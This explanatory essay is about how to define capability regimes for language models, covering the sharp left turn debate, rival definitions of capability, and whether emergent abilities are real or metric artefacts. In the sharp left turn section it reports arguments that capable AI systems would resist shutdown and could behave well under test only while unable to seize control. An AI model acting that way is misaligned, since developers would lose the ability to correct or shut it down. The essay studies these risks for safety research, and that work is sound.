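# How to define a capability regime for a large language model

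## What is a capability regime?

A capability regime is a range of large language models, or a stretch of one model's development, within which the same generalisations hold about what the models can do, how they work inside, or which safeguards are enough to keep them safe. AI safety researchers use the phrase freely, but they have no agreed way to tell which regime a given model is in. Part of the difficulty is that they lack a rigorous conception of capabilities, which the survey *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) lists as an open problem in its own right.

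### How developers build and test a language model

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Given a passage of text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). In pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, developers run the network on an enormous body of text and adjust the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Post-training covers all later training, including instruction tuning, where the model learns from examples of requests and good answers, and reinforcement learning, where it attempts tasks and a reward signal strengthens behaviour that succeeds.

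The loss measures how badly the model predicts. For a text of N tokens it is

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(tokenₜ | all earlier tokens),

the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 (with natural logarithms). One that gives it one chance in a hundred has a loss of 4.6. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that the training took. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, so 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens come to about 1.2 × 10²² operations.

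A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The score is the model's performance under the benchmark's conditions, which can be well below its capability, meaning what it could do under suitable conditions. Scores also may not rise steadily as training compute increases. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a much-cited case from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests. Small models appear unable to do its modular arithmetic task, but accuracy suddenly begins to climb once training passes about 10²² operations. It is quite unclear whether this climb marks the start of a new regime.

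### Regimes, levels, thresholds and phases

"Level", "threshold" and "phase" are often used in place of "regime", but they mean different things, as water flowing through a pipe shows. Engineers describe the flow by its Reynolds number, which rises with the speed of the water and the width of the pipe. A Reynolds number of 1,500 is a level, which is only a position on a scale. Up to roughly 2,000, the water moves in smooth layers, and the pressure needed to drive it grows in proportion to its speed. Well above that, the flow is turbulent and the pressure grows roughly with the square of the speed. Smooth and turbulent flow are regimes because a formula fitted to one gives wrong answers in the other. If the plant manager orders the staff to throttle the pump at 1,800, that number is a threshold, a line that triggers a decision and that the manager can set based on caution or cost. Ice and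 liquid water are phases, which are states of matter with their own laws, and water stays in the liquid phase when its flow becomes turbulent.

The same distinctions apply to models. Sixty per cent on a mathematics benchmark is a level. "We tighten security once the model can help a novice build a weapon" states a threshold. "People who read the model's work still catch its mistakes" is a claim about a regime, because it generalises about these models and implies that the generalisation may stop holding somewhere. The end of a regime need not coincide with a threshold anyone has set, and a threshold can fall in the middle of a regime.

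"Phase", the most tempting substitute for "regime", implies a natural boundary. *Emergence* (2025), a survey that runs from physics to computer science, compares the arrival of ChatGPT to a phase transition and treats the comparison as more than a metaphor because a quantitative change in scale had produced a qualitative change in behaviour. That description fits a change of flow in the pipe as well as it fits freezing water, so it is enough to identify a regime but not, by itself, a phase. Scaling-law theory also uses "regime" for the way error falls as data or model size grows, but that sense is not relevant to what follows.

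The meaning of "regime" varies even within safety writing. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), which began as an internal document at the AI company Anthropic, uses the word in at least three ways. The first is an "Apollo regime", a world in which making AI safe is about as hard as the Moon landings were. The second is the regime in which people can understand what a model is doing by reviewing it directly. The third is the regime in which developers do relatively little reinforcement learning, so that training mostly draws out characters the model had already learned from text. Only the last two describe models, and the essay places the models of late 2025 in both, with some hedging about the third.

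Direct review comes closest to a criterion that others could check, but it doesn't specify how skilled the reviewers are, how long they get, or how many faults they may miss before the regime is over. Without these details, nobody can check whether the late-2025 judgement holds for a model released a year later.

A related boundary is the point at which a company has to change its argument that a model is safe. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes the usual argument, which is that tests show the model cannot do anything dangerous. Once a model can do dangerous things, the developer has to argue that it cannot do them while closely monitored, and evaluators have to test the countermeasures as well as the model. Buck Shlegeris, an evaluations researcher, told Transformer that he expected the usual argument to fail within a year.

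These boundaries may not coincide. A model might be able to do real damage while its work is still easy to read. Some problems ease as ability grows. A far more capable system would have less trouble working out what people want, which removes one kind of accident, but its plans would be harder for people to follow. So the question "which regime is this model in?" is incomplete until someone specifies which generalisation it concerns.

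### The sharp left turn

The sharp left turn, an argument about alignment, is the clearest illustration of why it matters where a regime ends. Anwar and colleagues define an aligned system as one that is trying to behave as its developer intends, even if it fails for lack of ability.

Nate Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, expects that some team will eventually build a system that generalises far beyond its training, well enough to master physics, bioengineering and psychology. It would not need specific training for its most skilled feats, just as humans reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering. He argues that the system's alignment would prove shallow at the same moment and fail to generalise.

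His central analogy is human evolution. Natural selection shaped apes for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the spread of their genes through their own offspring and those of relatives. Apes ate because they were hungry and mated because it felt good, and in their environment those drives served fitness well enough. Their human descendants became able to reason about fitness explicitly, but they did not adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms to have sex without reproducing.

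Soares also gives a reason to expect systems to become competent without adopting the developer's preferred goal. Many different training tasks teach the same lessons about thinking accurately and usefully, because the same simple logic underlies them all, so systems tend to become competent from many starting points. Those lessons don't determine what a system uses its competence for, and nothing pulls it as strongly towards the developer's preferred goal. A competent system also has a reason to avoid shutdown whatever its goal is, so growing competence works against the habits that training put in.

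He illustrates this with a fictional company, OpenMind, that trains systems in games and simulations. The systems learn to pursue objectives stated in English, let designated characters remove them from a game, avoid strip-mining the landscape in Minecraft and answer moral dilemmas correctly. OpenMind concludes that alignment was easy. Then one system takes the turn. Its training against wishful thinking still works afterward, but its training to accept shutdown does not. OpenMind's test results were all genuine, but they came from the regime before the change.

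*A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives a more everyday example. Suppose you are thinking of making your co-worker Bob dictator of the country, and you first test him as mock dictator of your town. His good behaviour there is little evidence of how he would rule the country, because abusing mock power under observation is a different option from ordering an army to intimidate parliament. Similarly, an AI that people can test safely has no realistic option of seizing control, so its good behaviour is little evidence about the AI whose behaviour matters most, which does have that option.

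How much of this has to be true for the danger to be real? The one-sentence definition in the Alignment Forum's *Sharp Left Turn* entry has capabilities generalising across many domains while alignment properties from earlier stages do not. Speed, which the name suggests, does not appear in it. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues took the argument apart more carefully, into three claims with two optional additions:

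1. Capabilities generalise far, to domains that nobody optimised for in training. Optionally, (a) they do so in all domains at once, and (b) they do so in an abrupt transition.
2. Alignment techniques that worked before fail during the transition, so that qualitatively different ones become necessary.
3. People cannot intervene, either because they do not notice in time or because they notice and make no progress.

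Claim 1 is about a change of regime in abilities, and claim 2 is about a change of regime in safeguards. Either could be true without the other. Only 1(b) says the change is abrupt. Krakovna and colleagues propose that this could happen if many skills improve steadily but are all held back by one missing skill, which the system then acquires. Its existing abilities would suddenly become much more effective. Their example of such a skill is situational awareness, a system's understanding that it is an AI in training and of how its training and deployment work. But a gradual change would also be enough for claims 1 and 2, and a definition of regimes that covered only jumps would exclude it.

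Quintin Pope disputes the evolutionary evidence. He points out that in most animals, whatever an individual learns is lost at death, and only genes carry information forward. If a brain makes two learning updates per second and a generation lasts twenty years, each generation has about 1.2 billion learning updates but only one genetic update. If human culture preserved even one ten-thousandth of that learning, knowledge would have accumulated roughly 100,000 times faster than evolution could add it. On this account, the human leap came from removing a limit specific to evolution. AI developers do not run billions of learning steps inside a model and then throw away the result, so AI cannot make a similar leap by starting to keep what it learns.

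Pope still thinks fast progress is possible, through AI systems that do AI research or seek out new training data. He expects alignment techniques to mostly keep working if that happens. He lists eight techniques and eleven recent capability advances, and expects no catastrophic interference between any pair, except for methods that depend on a model's internal structure. He suggests testing this by combining a randomly chosen technique and advance, then measuring whether the technique becomes less effective.

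This is the most testable proposal in the exchange. Pope's eleven advances are ordinary improvements, such as a better ratio of data to model size or training runs spread over many small processors. If alignment techniques still work after all eleven, Soares can reply that the advances were steps within the old regime. He could say this after any success, because he has not specified where the old regime ends.

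Steven Byrnes (2025) reviews both sides in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*. He agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor analogy for AI training, but thinks that Pope's account of culture covers only part of what happened. Byrnes argues that open-ended progress needs generation of ideas, selection of the good ones, and accumulation, so that new ideas build on the ones selected. Pope explains how humans share ideas but says much less about how they tell good ideas from bad. Byrnes writes that a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, with no new data and no software to check their proofs.

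Byrnes imagines a demigod named Ev in place of evolution. She designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to reproduce successfully. She gives them sensible drives, such as a taste for sweet food and an aversion to injury, tests the design in Africa, and leaves. When she returns, humans still have every drive she installed, but they also have ice cream, video games and hormonal birth control. They have changed their surroundings so much that the old drives no longer produce the old behaviour. Byrnes thinks that AI systems with all three ingredients would do the same. Their abilities would survive the change because facts keep correcting false beliefs in any environment, but nothing similar corrects bad goals.

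Byrnes also acknowledges the opposite case, that people usually find it easier to know what they want than how to get it. A person with no idea how to make a super-plague can still be firmly against one, and an AI that learned this preference could apply it to things that nobody yet knows how to do. In that sense, alignment might generalize further than capability. Byrnes attributes much of the disagreement to how much autonomy each side assumes the AI has. People who supply the judgement at every step can clarify their wishes as new options appear, but they may not get the chance if the system runs the process by itself. He leans towards pessimism, and thinks the transition will probably take longer than a single training run.

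In the exchange beneath Byrnes's review, one reader argued that extra computing power improves performance only slowly, so each generation of models should resemble the last and there should be some warning. Byrnes answered that he meant a different kind of improvement. Humans today can do vastly more than humans 100,000 years ago with much the same brains, and no outsider supplied bigger brains or better training. He placed the regime's boundary at the point where AI systems can improve in that way, and held that publicly available models of early 2025 had not begun to cross it. Both found the prospect frightening, but they used different variables to locate the boundary.

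### How would anyone recognise the change?

Soares anticipates the charge that his claim is unfalsifiable. He says in advance that he would not count it as evidence against the claim that language models answer moral questions as well as they answer other questions. He says a technical understanding of intelligence would change his mind, as would passing some "hopefully-I'll-know-it-when-I-see-it" capability thresholds without a sharp left turn. This is candid, but it lets Soares decide after the fact which observation is decisive for his own theory.

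Because of the same gap, optimists and pessimists can draw opposite conclusions from the same models. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* finds it encouraging that current models, when asked whether they are cheating on a task, admit it and call the cheating bad. The biggest objection it considers is that AI systems are not yet smart enough to take over. If so, their good behaviour may last only as long as the current capability regime.

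This problem also affects experiments on weaker models. Adam Jermyn argues in *It matters when the first sharp left turn happens* that a sharp left turn at a low level of ability would be far less dangerous, since researchers could study the failure before systems became powerful. They would not have that chance if the turn came near human level. He suggests putting weak models in environments that encourage alignment failure, so that the problem appears sooner. The suggestion is sensible, but its value depends on whether a failure provoked in a weak model has the same causes as one in a strong model, which is again a question about regimes.

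The debate lacks an operational definition, a procedure anyone can use to decide whether the term applies. Byrnes's locked building provides part of one. A test based on it would give a system a month with no human help and no new data, and compare its scores on hidden problems before and after. The testers would decide in advance how large a gain counts, in how many fields, and whether the gain has to continue in a second month. Byrnes proposes no such protocol and might well reject this one, but two people who disagreed about the sharp left turn could learn something from running it.

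A procedure alone does not make a good definition, though, and four tests help to sort the candidates.

The definition of a capability regime has to be measurable. Someone with reasonable access to a model must be able to test whether it is in the regime. "Wildly superintelligent" doesn't meet this requirement until someone specifies how to measure it.

A boundary between capability regimes must come from the models, not from the method used to measure them. Water freezes at the same temperature whether the thermometer reads in Celsius or Fahrenheit. But a pass mark of 60 per cent separates students who scored 59 from students who scored 60 only until the examiner moves the mark. A boundary between models is likewise a product of the test if changing the scoring rule, the choice of tasks or the wording of the prompts makes it disappear.

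A definition should also predict something beyond the measurements used to draw it. For example, a boundary based on mathematics scores would be informative if it also predicted where human review begins to miss faults, or where one of Pope's alignment techniques stops working, but not if it only showed that the higher-scoring models are better at mathematics. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski treat evaluation as inference from a limited set of tests to a whole family of tasks, and work out mathematically when a single guarantee can cover several environments. Such a guarantee does not automatically extend across environments, so inferring a broad regime from a handful of scores is risky.

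Finally, independent evaluators should agree on which regime a model belongs to, and more often than they would by chance. If nine models in ten belong to the old regime, and two evaluators assign labels at random in that proportion, they will agree on 82 per cent of models (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Statisticians correct for this with a coefficient called kappa, which equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). Kappa is zero for these two evaluators because they agree only as often as chance predicts.

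A definition can easily satisfy some of these tests at the expense of others. A threshold at a round number of training operations is measurable, and anyone with the developer's records will place a model on the same side of it, but it may predict very little about what the model does. Open-ended autonomous learning would predict a great deal if Byrnes is right, but without something like the month-long protocol, two laboratories could examine the same system and disagree about whether such learning had begun.

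## When does a model have a capability?

Two laboratories could disagree even about whether a model can add. There are 8,100 questions of the form "What is x + y?" in which x and y each run from 10 to 99. People will differ over how many of these a model must get right, whether it may see worked examples first, and whether it matters how it arrived at the answers. The same disagreements apply to any regime defined by what models can do.

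*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* points out that researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were capabilities. Anwar and colleagues describe the resulting disputes over theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. Papers on it have reached conflicting conclusions about language models because they tested different samples. One side then reports a surprising failure, or attributes a success to a quirk of the test items. To get beyond these disputes, Anwar and colleagues want researchers to define what it means for a capability to be absent from a model, partially present or robustly present, and they sketch three definitions that might help.

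### Outputs, circuits and hidden factors

On the domain account, a model f has a capability g over a domain A if f approximates g on the inputs in A, written f|_A ≈ g. Here g is the addition function and A might be the 8,100 two-digit addition questions. A model can therefore have the capability to add two-digit numbers but not twenty-digit ones. An evaluator tests a sample of questions from A and extends the claim to the untested ones using mathematical results, such as results about how smoothly the model's outputs vary.

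The choice of A matters a great deal. A program that prints 57 whatever it receives adds perfectly over the 38 questions, out of 8,100, whose answer is 57 (10 + 47 through 47 + 10). Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, give an example of a language model that behaves like this program because its prompt reads "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" If that instruction came before every question, an obedient model would get less than half a per cent of the 8,100 right, though the same model might get them all right without it. So A has to specify the wording of the prompts as well as the numbers.

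On the internal-computation account, a model can add if it contains a circuit, a part of the network that computes sums, whether or not that circuit is active. The obedient model may well have such a circuit that is inactive when it prints 57, but its answer is no evidence either way. This account suits a developer who worries about a dangerous skill that a model never displays but that a little fine-tuning could bring out. However, circuits are hard to find in large models, and the definition is broad, since it would count a circuit that adds correctly even if no other part of the network ever used the result.

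The latent-factor account comes from psychology, where researchers infer human abilities from how scores on many tests vary together. Anwar and colleagues suggest doing the same with a population of models. General skill at arithmetic, for instance, might explain why some models do well on sums, percentages and invoices. They warn that a factor may not match anything a person would naturally call a capability, and that naming it anyway could mislead. For example, with the 57 prompt, models that obey the instruction and models that ignore it and add will all answer 57 to 23 + 34, so the question doesn't separate them. If the question changes to 23 + 35 but the instruction doesn't, the obedient models fail and the disobedient ones pass. A test full of such questions would yield a factor for disobedience, which an evaluator could easily label "arithmetic".

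A latent ability can still be more informative than a raw score. Suppose a model always adds two-digit numbers correctly and never manages five-digit ones. It scores 90 per cent on a test where nine in ten questions use two-digit numbers and the rest use five-digit ones, and 10 per cent if the proportions are reversed. The longest numbers it can reliably add are the same in both cases. Burden (2024) recommends in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* that evaluators report such properties, for example the size of the largest maze a system can reliably solve, because they should not change with the mix of questions.

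### What an evaluator has to specify

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin break a capability claim into parts. A query is one instance of the task, here the pair (23, 34), and a success condition is what counts as getting it right. The operationalisation construct is the evaluator's choice of how to generate queries and judge the responses. A benchmark fixes one such choice, which makes results comparable between laboratories but leaves a gap between the ability it tests and the one people need when they use the model.

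Construct validity concerns how well the construct fits the capability. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines it as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is intended to measure. A set of sums that never require carrying lacks content validity because it leaves out an important part of addition. The set would lack predictive validity if scores on it did not predict how the model later handles real invoices. Burden adds that a test can be valid for one population and useless for another. A dog would score zero on a written intelligence test, at least partly because it cannot read.

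The same doubt arises about tests that models pass. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) reports that models with strong scores on established reasoning benchmarks had difficulty with tasks in invented languages. The more plausible explanation, according to the paper, is that some of the benchmarks lack construct validity. It rejects the alternative, that the new tasks measure something other than reasoning, on the grounds that reasoning requires abstracting from meaning.

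Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with the next-token predictor at its core, so everything else about the test belongs to the background conditions. These include the tokenizer that splits up the text, the rule for picking the next token, a chatbot's hidden instructions and content filters, and the prompting strategy, which is the procedure that turns (23, 34) into "What is 23 + 34?"

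They admit that this division is largely a convention, and suggest that whatever stays fixed across all evaluations can count as part of the model. They also suggest that a sufficiently complex set of linked calls to a model may count as a new model. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) adopt the same division in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* and count tools and token limits as background conditions. A regime might therefore cover a set of parameters or the whole product built around them, and the evaluator has to say which.

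### Reliability, competence and coincidence

A single right answer is weak evidence that a model has a capability, because the model could have produced it by chance. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model called UNIFORM that picks every token at random. If its vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, including 57, it will begin its answer to 23 + 34 with 57 about once in 50,000 attempts. They therefore first require reliability, since the more reliably a model succeeds, the stronger the evidence that it has the ability. How reliable it must be depends on the task. Even one success at producing hate speech may be a concern.

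One wrong answer is also weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. Since Noam Chomsky's work in the 1960s, cognitive scientists have distinguished competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test about other people's false beliefs because she doesn't understand the wording of the question. Similarly, a model that has only been pre-trained may be unable to answer such a test in the required format but still assign the right completion a higher probability than the wrong one. Harding and Sharadin require that an ability can stay the same while the method of eliciting it changes.

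A simple definition would satisfy both requirements: a model can add if it reliably adds under some background conditions. Harding and Sharadin call this the orthodox analysis and believe that most machine-learning practitioners assume it. But a prompting strategy can be any function from queries to prompts, so it could compute each sum and include the answer in the prompt: "Output 57. What is 23 + 34?" Any model that can copy a number would then get all 8,100 questions right, and the definition would count it as able to add. By the same trick, it would count as able to factorise enormous integers.

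They therefore add a non-coincidence condition, which says that a success is not evidence of an ability if the model was doing something else that happened to produce the right answer. This happens in real evaluations. McCoy and colleagues showed in 2019 that much of the early language model BERT's success at judging whether one sentence follows from another came from shortcuts, such as looking for shared words. BERT did worse on examples designed so that the shortcuts would fail. Kıcıman and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 had largely memorised a dataset of causes and effects that researchers use to test causal reasoning.

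### What it means for a model to try

Since the early twentieth century, philosophers have proposed that a person can do something if they would succeed when they tried. Harding and Sharadin adapt this to models. On their conditional analysis, a model can do X if, under some background conditions, it succeeds at X reliably across queries when its output is best explained by its being directed at doing X. They call being directed at X "trying" for convenience and do not claim that models have intentions.

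Harding and Sharadin also propose a behavioural test for whether an output is directed at addition. The output passes if it changes when the evaluator changes the input in a way that matters to addition, and stays the same when the change does not matter. If a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?", the evaluator can change 23 to 24, which should give 58, and then ask for "the sum of 23 and 34", which should still give 57. The model that was told to output 57 fails because it still prints 57 after 23 becomes 24. They also consider a model that was told to output a random number between 50 and 60 and happens to print 57. It fails because rewording the question is likely to change the number.

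Similarly, *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (2023) treats performance as competent when it is determined by the properties relevant to the task and unaffected by others. In "the chicken crosses the road", for example, the number of chickens should determine the form of the verb.

An evaluator generates many queries, runs them under several sets of background conditions, discards the outputs that fail the test, and measures success on the rest. Suppose a model gets 588 of 1,000 sums right, and another 400 of its outputs are refusals that do not depend on the numbers. Discarding the refusals leaves 600 outputs, of which 98 per cent are right. If only ten outputs had survived, even a perfect score would be weak evidence of the capability. Harding and Sharadin warn against drawing conclusions from a narrow range of attempts.

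In the behavioural test, the evaluator has to pick changes that alter the correct answer. Changing 23 + 34 to 24 + 33 does not change the answer, so a perfect adder would give the same output and fail a literal reading of the test. For some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input matters, so there may be no irrelevant changes to make.

A harder problem is that a model can pass the test for one capability when a different explanation fits its answers better. Consider a model that adds the digits in each column but never carries from the units. It answers 52 to 27 + 35, and it gets 55 per cent of the 8,100 questions right. If 27 becomes 28 it answers 53, and if the wording changes it still answers 52. It passes the test, so its mistakes count as failed attempts at addition. But "adding without carrying" predicts all its answers, including the mistakes. An evaluator who preferred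 that explanation would discard every output and have no evidence about addition left. Harding and Sharadin tell evaluators to choose their test in advance, which stops them from adjusting it later to suit the results but does not settle which rival explanations to consider. They accept that behaviour alone cannot always decide between explanations, and that evaluators may have to look inside the model.

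The conditional analysis is especially useful for understanding safety training. Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards responses that people prefer, to stop models from producing hate speech. Harding and Sharadin argue that this usually leaves the ability in place and makes the model less likely to try, since clever prompts or a little further training can bring the behaviour back. A benchmark that counted refusals as failures would wrongly suggest that the model had lost the ability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) makes a related point about propensities, which are a system's behavioural tendencies, such as its attitude to risk. Systems with similar capabilities but different propensities differed predictably in how well they performed tasks.

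If the training worked so well that no prompt could make the model try, the model would intuitively have lost the ability, yet it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. This is an old objection to conditional accounts of human ability, and *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (Vetter and Jaster, 2017) finds that newer accounts based on dispositions inherit some of the same problems. Harding and Sharadin would repair this by requiring that the model have some action practically available to it that would lead to X. For a language model, they would measure availability by the probability of the relevant outputs.

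If we allow too wide a range of background conditions, we may credit a model with too many abilities. Anwar and colleagues describe work in which a model that could already add learned to multiply from a prompt that explained the method in full. They ask whether the prompt revealed an ability or created one. On the conditional analysis, the model could multiply before it saw the prompt, because the prompt is only a background condition. By the same reasoning, a model that follows written instructions well enough can do almost anything that someone can write instructions for. Harding and Sharadin respond to this problem by distinguishing this general ability from a deployment-specific one, which allows only the background conditions that users of a particular product can bring about.

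### The theory behind a score

Evaluators rarely state which definition of capability they use. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that every evaluation assumes a theory of capability, and they borrow five candidates from psychology and educational testing. Classical test theory treats a score φ as a true score θ plus random error ε, so capability is average performance. Item response theory estimates ability θ by modeling the probability of a correct answer as σ(aθ − b), where b is the question's difficulty, a is how strongly success on it depends on ability, and σ converts any number into a probability. The same percentage on harder questions then implies greater ability.

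Cognitive diagnostic models describe capability as a set of separate skills. Under classical test theory, the language model that forgets to carry has a capability of 55 per cent. A cognitive diagnostic model could show that the language model has mastered adding digits but not carrying, while allowing for occasional slips and lucky guesses. Bayesian networks also let some skills depend on others, and response-time models take account of how long an answer takes.

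Jo and Wilson applied four of these theories (leaving out response times) to the same data from seven open models on eight tasks with reworded questions. Classical test theory and item response theory ranked the models in mostly the same order. But one model had equal accuracy on a word-category task and a sarcasm task, and item response theory gave it a lower ability on sarcasm because those questions were easier. Estimates of social reasoning rose markedly when Jo and Wilson replaced the cognitive diagnostic model with a Bayesian network, which could attribute some of the same mistakes to poor world knowledge. This shows that conclusions about a model's capabilities can change even when its answers don't, but it doesn't establish how good these models are at social reasoning, because Jo and Wilson chose the map of skills themselves.

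Some researchers doubt that theories built for people suit language models. These theories usually treat a person's slips as random errors that average out over a long test, but a model's answers can shift systematically with phrasing, settings or earlier conversation. Most benchmarks word each question only one way, and the questions often come from the same writers, so a longer test may repeat the same bias.

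Jo and Wilson want evaluators to publish an Evaluation Card stating what a higher score means, what structure the tasks have, which sources of variation they allowed for, and whether the results hold under other theories. They acknowledge that developers may only want a quick guide to whether a change helped, or a score that predicts failures in use, but argue that such scores still rest on assumptions, which matter once someone cites the score for another purpose.

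### Capability as a pattern across test items

*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (Li, Yuan and Xu, 2026) defines capability as a stable pattern of performance over structured groups of test items, called capability slices. It uses slices because a single failure is too noisy to show a weakness and a whole benchmark mixes too many abilities. The items in a slice share a background condition (the information the model has to work from, a narrower sense than Harding and Sharadin's), a task type, a solving operation and an output constraint. For example, sums that need carrying, presented as bare numbers and answered with a numeral, could form one slice, and sums whose numbers have to be found in a table could form another.

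Researchers at the Chinese technology company Baidu tested the idea on a model whose score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, fell by 46.82 per cent in relative terms after further pre-training. When they examined the output constraints, they found that the model often gave the right answer and then kept writing, because the training code had ignored errors on the token that marks the end of a text. Correcting this raised the score from 25.14 to 66.44, above its level before the further pre-training, with no change to the training data. The original drop was therefore not a change of regime in reasoning.

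The same method also revealed a real weakness in certain combinations of mathematical operations. Some combinations were harder than the results for pairs of operations would predict, so evaluators cannot always infer performance on a complex slice from performance on simpler ones.

Slices handle the 57 prompt fairly well, since an annotator would label it as copying and keep it out of the addition slices. But the label describes only the question, and a model can answer a real addition question from memory. The non-coincidence objection therefore still applies to consistent success across a slice, unless the slice includes questions that the model could not have memorised.

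### Where the boundary would fall

Suppose a developer follows one model through training. After 100 billion tokens, it has a circuit that adds, but the circuit doesn't affect its answers. After 200 billion, the model adds correctly if the prompt includes worked examples. After 300 billion, it answers "What is 23 + 34?" without help. Later, the developer trains it to decline arithmetic homework.

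On the internal-computation account, the adding regime starts at 100 billion tokens. On the conditional analysis, it starts at 200 billion if the answers pass the test for trying, because one suitable set of background conditions is enough. On the domain account, if A contains only plain questions, the regime starts at 300 billion and the model leaves it once it starts refusing those questions. On the conditional analysis, the model stays in the regime as long as some prompt can still get it to try.

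The latent-factor account doesn't by itself give a date when a model gains a capability. It places the model on a scale relative to other models, and someone would still have to find a break in that scale or choose a cut-off. Capability slices could give dozens of dates, as bare sums, word problems and tables each become reliable at different times. These dates would form one boundary only if many slices changed together, which evaluators could check.

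The conditional analysis also makes it much easier to show that a model has entered a regime than that it has not, because one good prompt can establish an ability, but a better prompt may still exist after a search fails. As evaluators improve their methods, they will tend to move the estimated boundary earlier. Since different models respond best to different prompts, Harding and Sharadin would test each model under the conditions that suit it. Two models that score very differently on the same prompt may therefore belong to the same regime.

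A developer who offers a model only through a filtered website could reasonably base the capability boundary on what users can get from that website. If the developer then publishes the parameters, anyone can remove the filter or fine-tune the model, and that boundary no longer applies even though the model has not changed.

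## Do sudden jumps in test scores mark a new regime?

The most obvious way to find a boundary between regimes is to plot test scores against training compute and look for a sudden rise, like the one on BIG-bench's modular arithmetic task. Researchers had reported dozens of these by 2022 and still disagree about whether the models changed abruptly or only their scores did.

### Emergent abilities

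*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". The paper plots published results from five families of models. Performance typically stays at the level of random guessing while training compute grows by several orders of magnitude, then climbs well above that level. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached 2 × 10²² operations, and Google's LaMDA models did so until it reached 10²³.

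Wei and colleagues argued that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from smaller models, which would mean that dangerous abilities might also appear without warning. Their best example is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing, and its developers suggested that changing the architecture might help. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance without those changes.

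However, Wei and colleagues acknowledged that the size at which an ability appears is not fixed. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 BIG-bench tasks where larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models were still close to guessing, possibly because it had better training data. Different methods can also lower the threshold. Training LaMDA models to write out intermediate steps began to help with eight-digit addition at about 9 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly 250 times less compute than GPT-3 needed for three-digit addition without the steps.

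### How steady progress can look abrupt

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the choice of metric creates most of these jumps. Suppose an answer is 10 tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and errors on different tokens are independent, its accuracy is p¹⁰.

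| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all 10 right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 70% | 3% | 3 |
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |

Suppose the loss per token is (N/c)^α for a model with N parameters, where c is positive and α is negative. The chance of getting a token right is then exp(−(N/c)^α), and accuracy on an answer of L tokens is roughly that chance to the power L. As N grows, accuracy stays close to zero and then rises sharply, while the number of wrong tokens falls steadily. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that token errors are not really independent, but the resulting curves look much like the published ones.

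Small tests make the jump look sharper. If answers are ten tokens long, a model that gets half the tokens right will answer about one question in a thousand correctly, so it has a 91 per cent chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions. Multiple-choice tests produce jumps in a different way, because they usually take the option with the highest probability as the model's answer. If a model raises the probability of the right option from 24 to 28 per cent while the other three share the rest equally, its answer changes from wrong to right.

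Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on four GPT-3 models doing two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy jumped for answers of four or five digits. But when they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, roughly the number of tokens someone would have to correct, performance improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. They also found that over 92 per cent of claims of emergence on BIG-bench involved two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grading. Finally, they created apparent emergent abilities in image-processing networks by choosing harsh metrics.

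The same arithmetic fits some well-known results. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) quotes figures from Ganguli and colleagues for accuracy on three-digit addition, which was 1 per cent at 6 billion parameters, 8 per cent at 13 billion and 80 per cent at 175 billion. If each answer has three independent digits, the accuracy per digit is the cube root of these scores, or about 22, 43 and 93 per cent. Per doubling of model size, accuracy on whole answers rises three times as fast between 13 and 175 billion parameters as between 6 and 13 billion. Accuracy per digit rises somewhat more slowly over the larger sizes, so the per-digit figures don't suggest a break at 13 billion.

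Berti and colleagues are not persuaded by the metric argument. They note that a model answering 2724 to 4237 + 5487 is only one token away from the right answer, 9724, but is wrong by 7,000. They also think that Schaeffer and colleagues set the threshold for emergence too high. Schaeffer and colleagues divide the range of results by the median step between neighbouring models, and require this emergence score to exceed 100. Berti and colleagues suggest that 20 might be enough, and give the example of four models scoring 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent. The steps are 5, 10 and 70 points, so the emergence score is 85/10, or 8.5. This shows that the measure can miss an obvious jump, but lowering the threshold to 20 would not be enough to detect this one.

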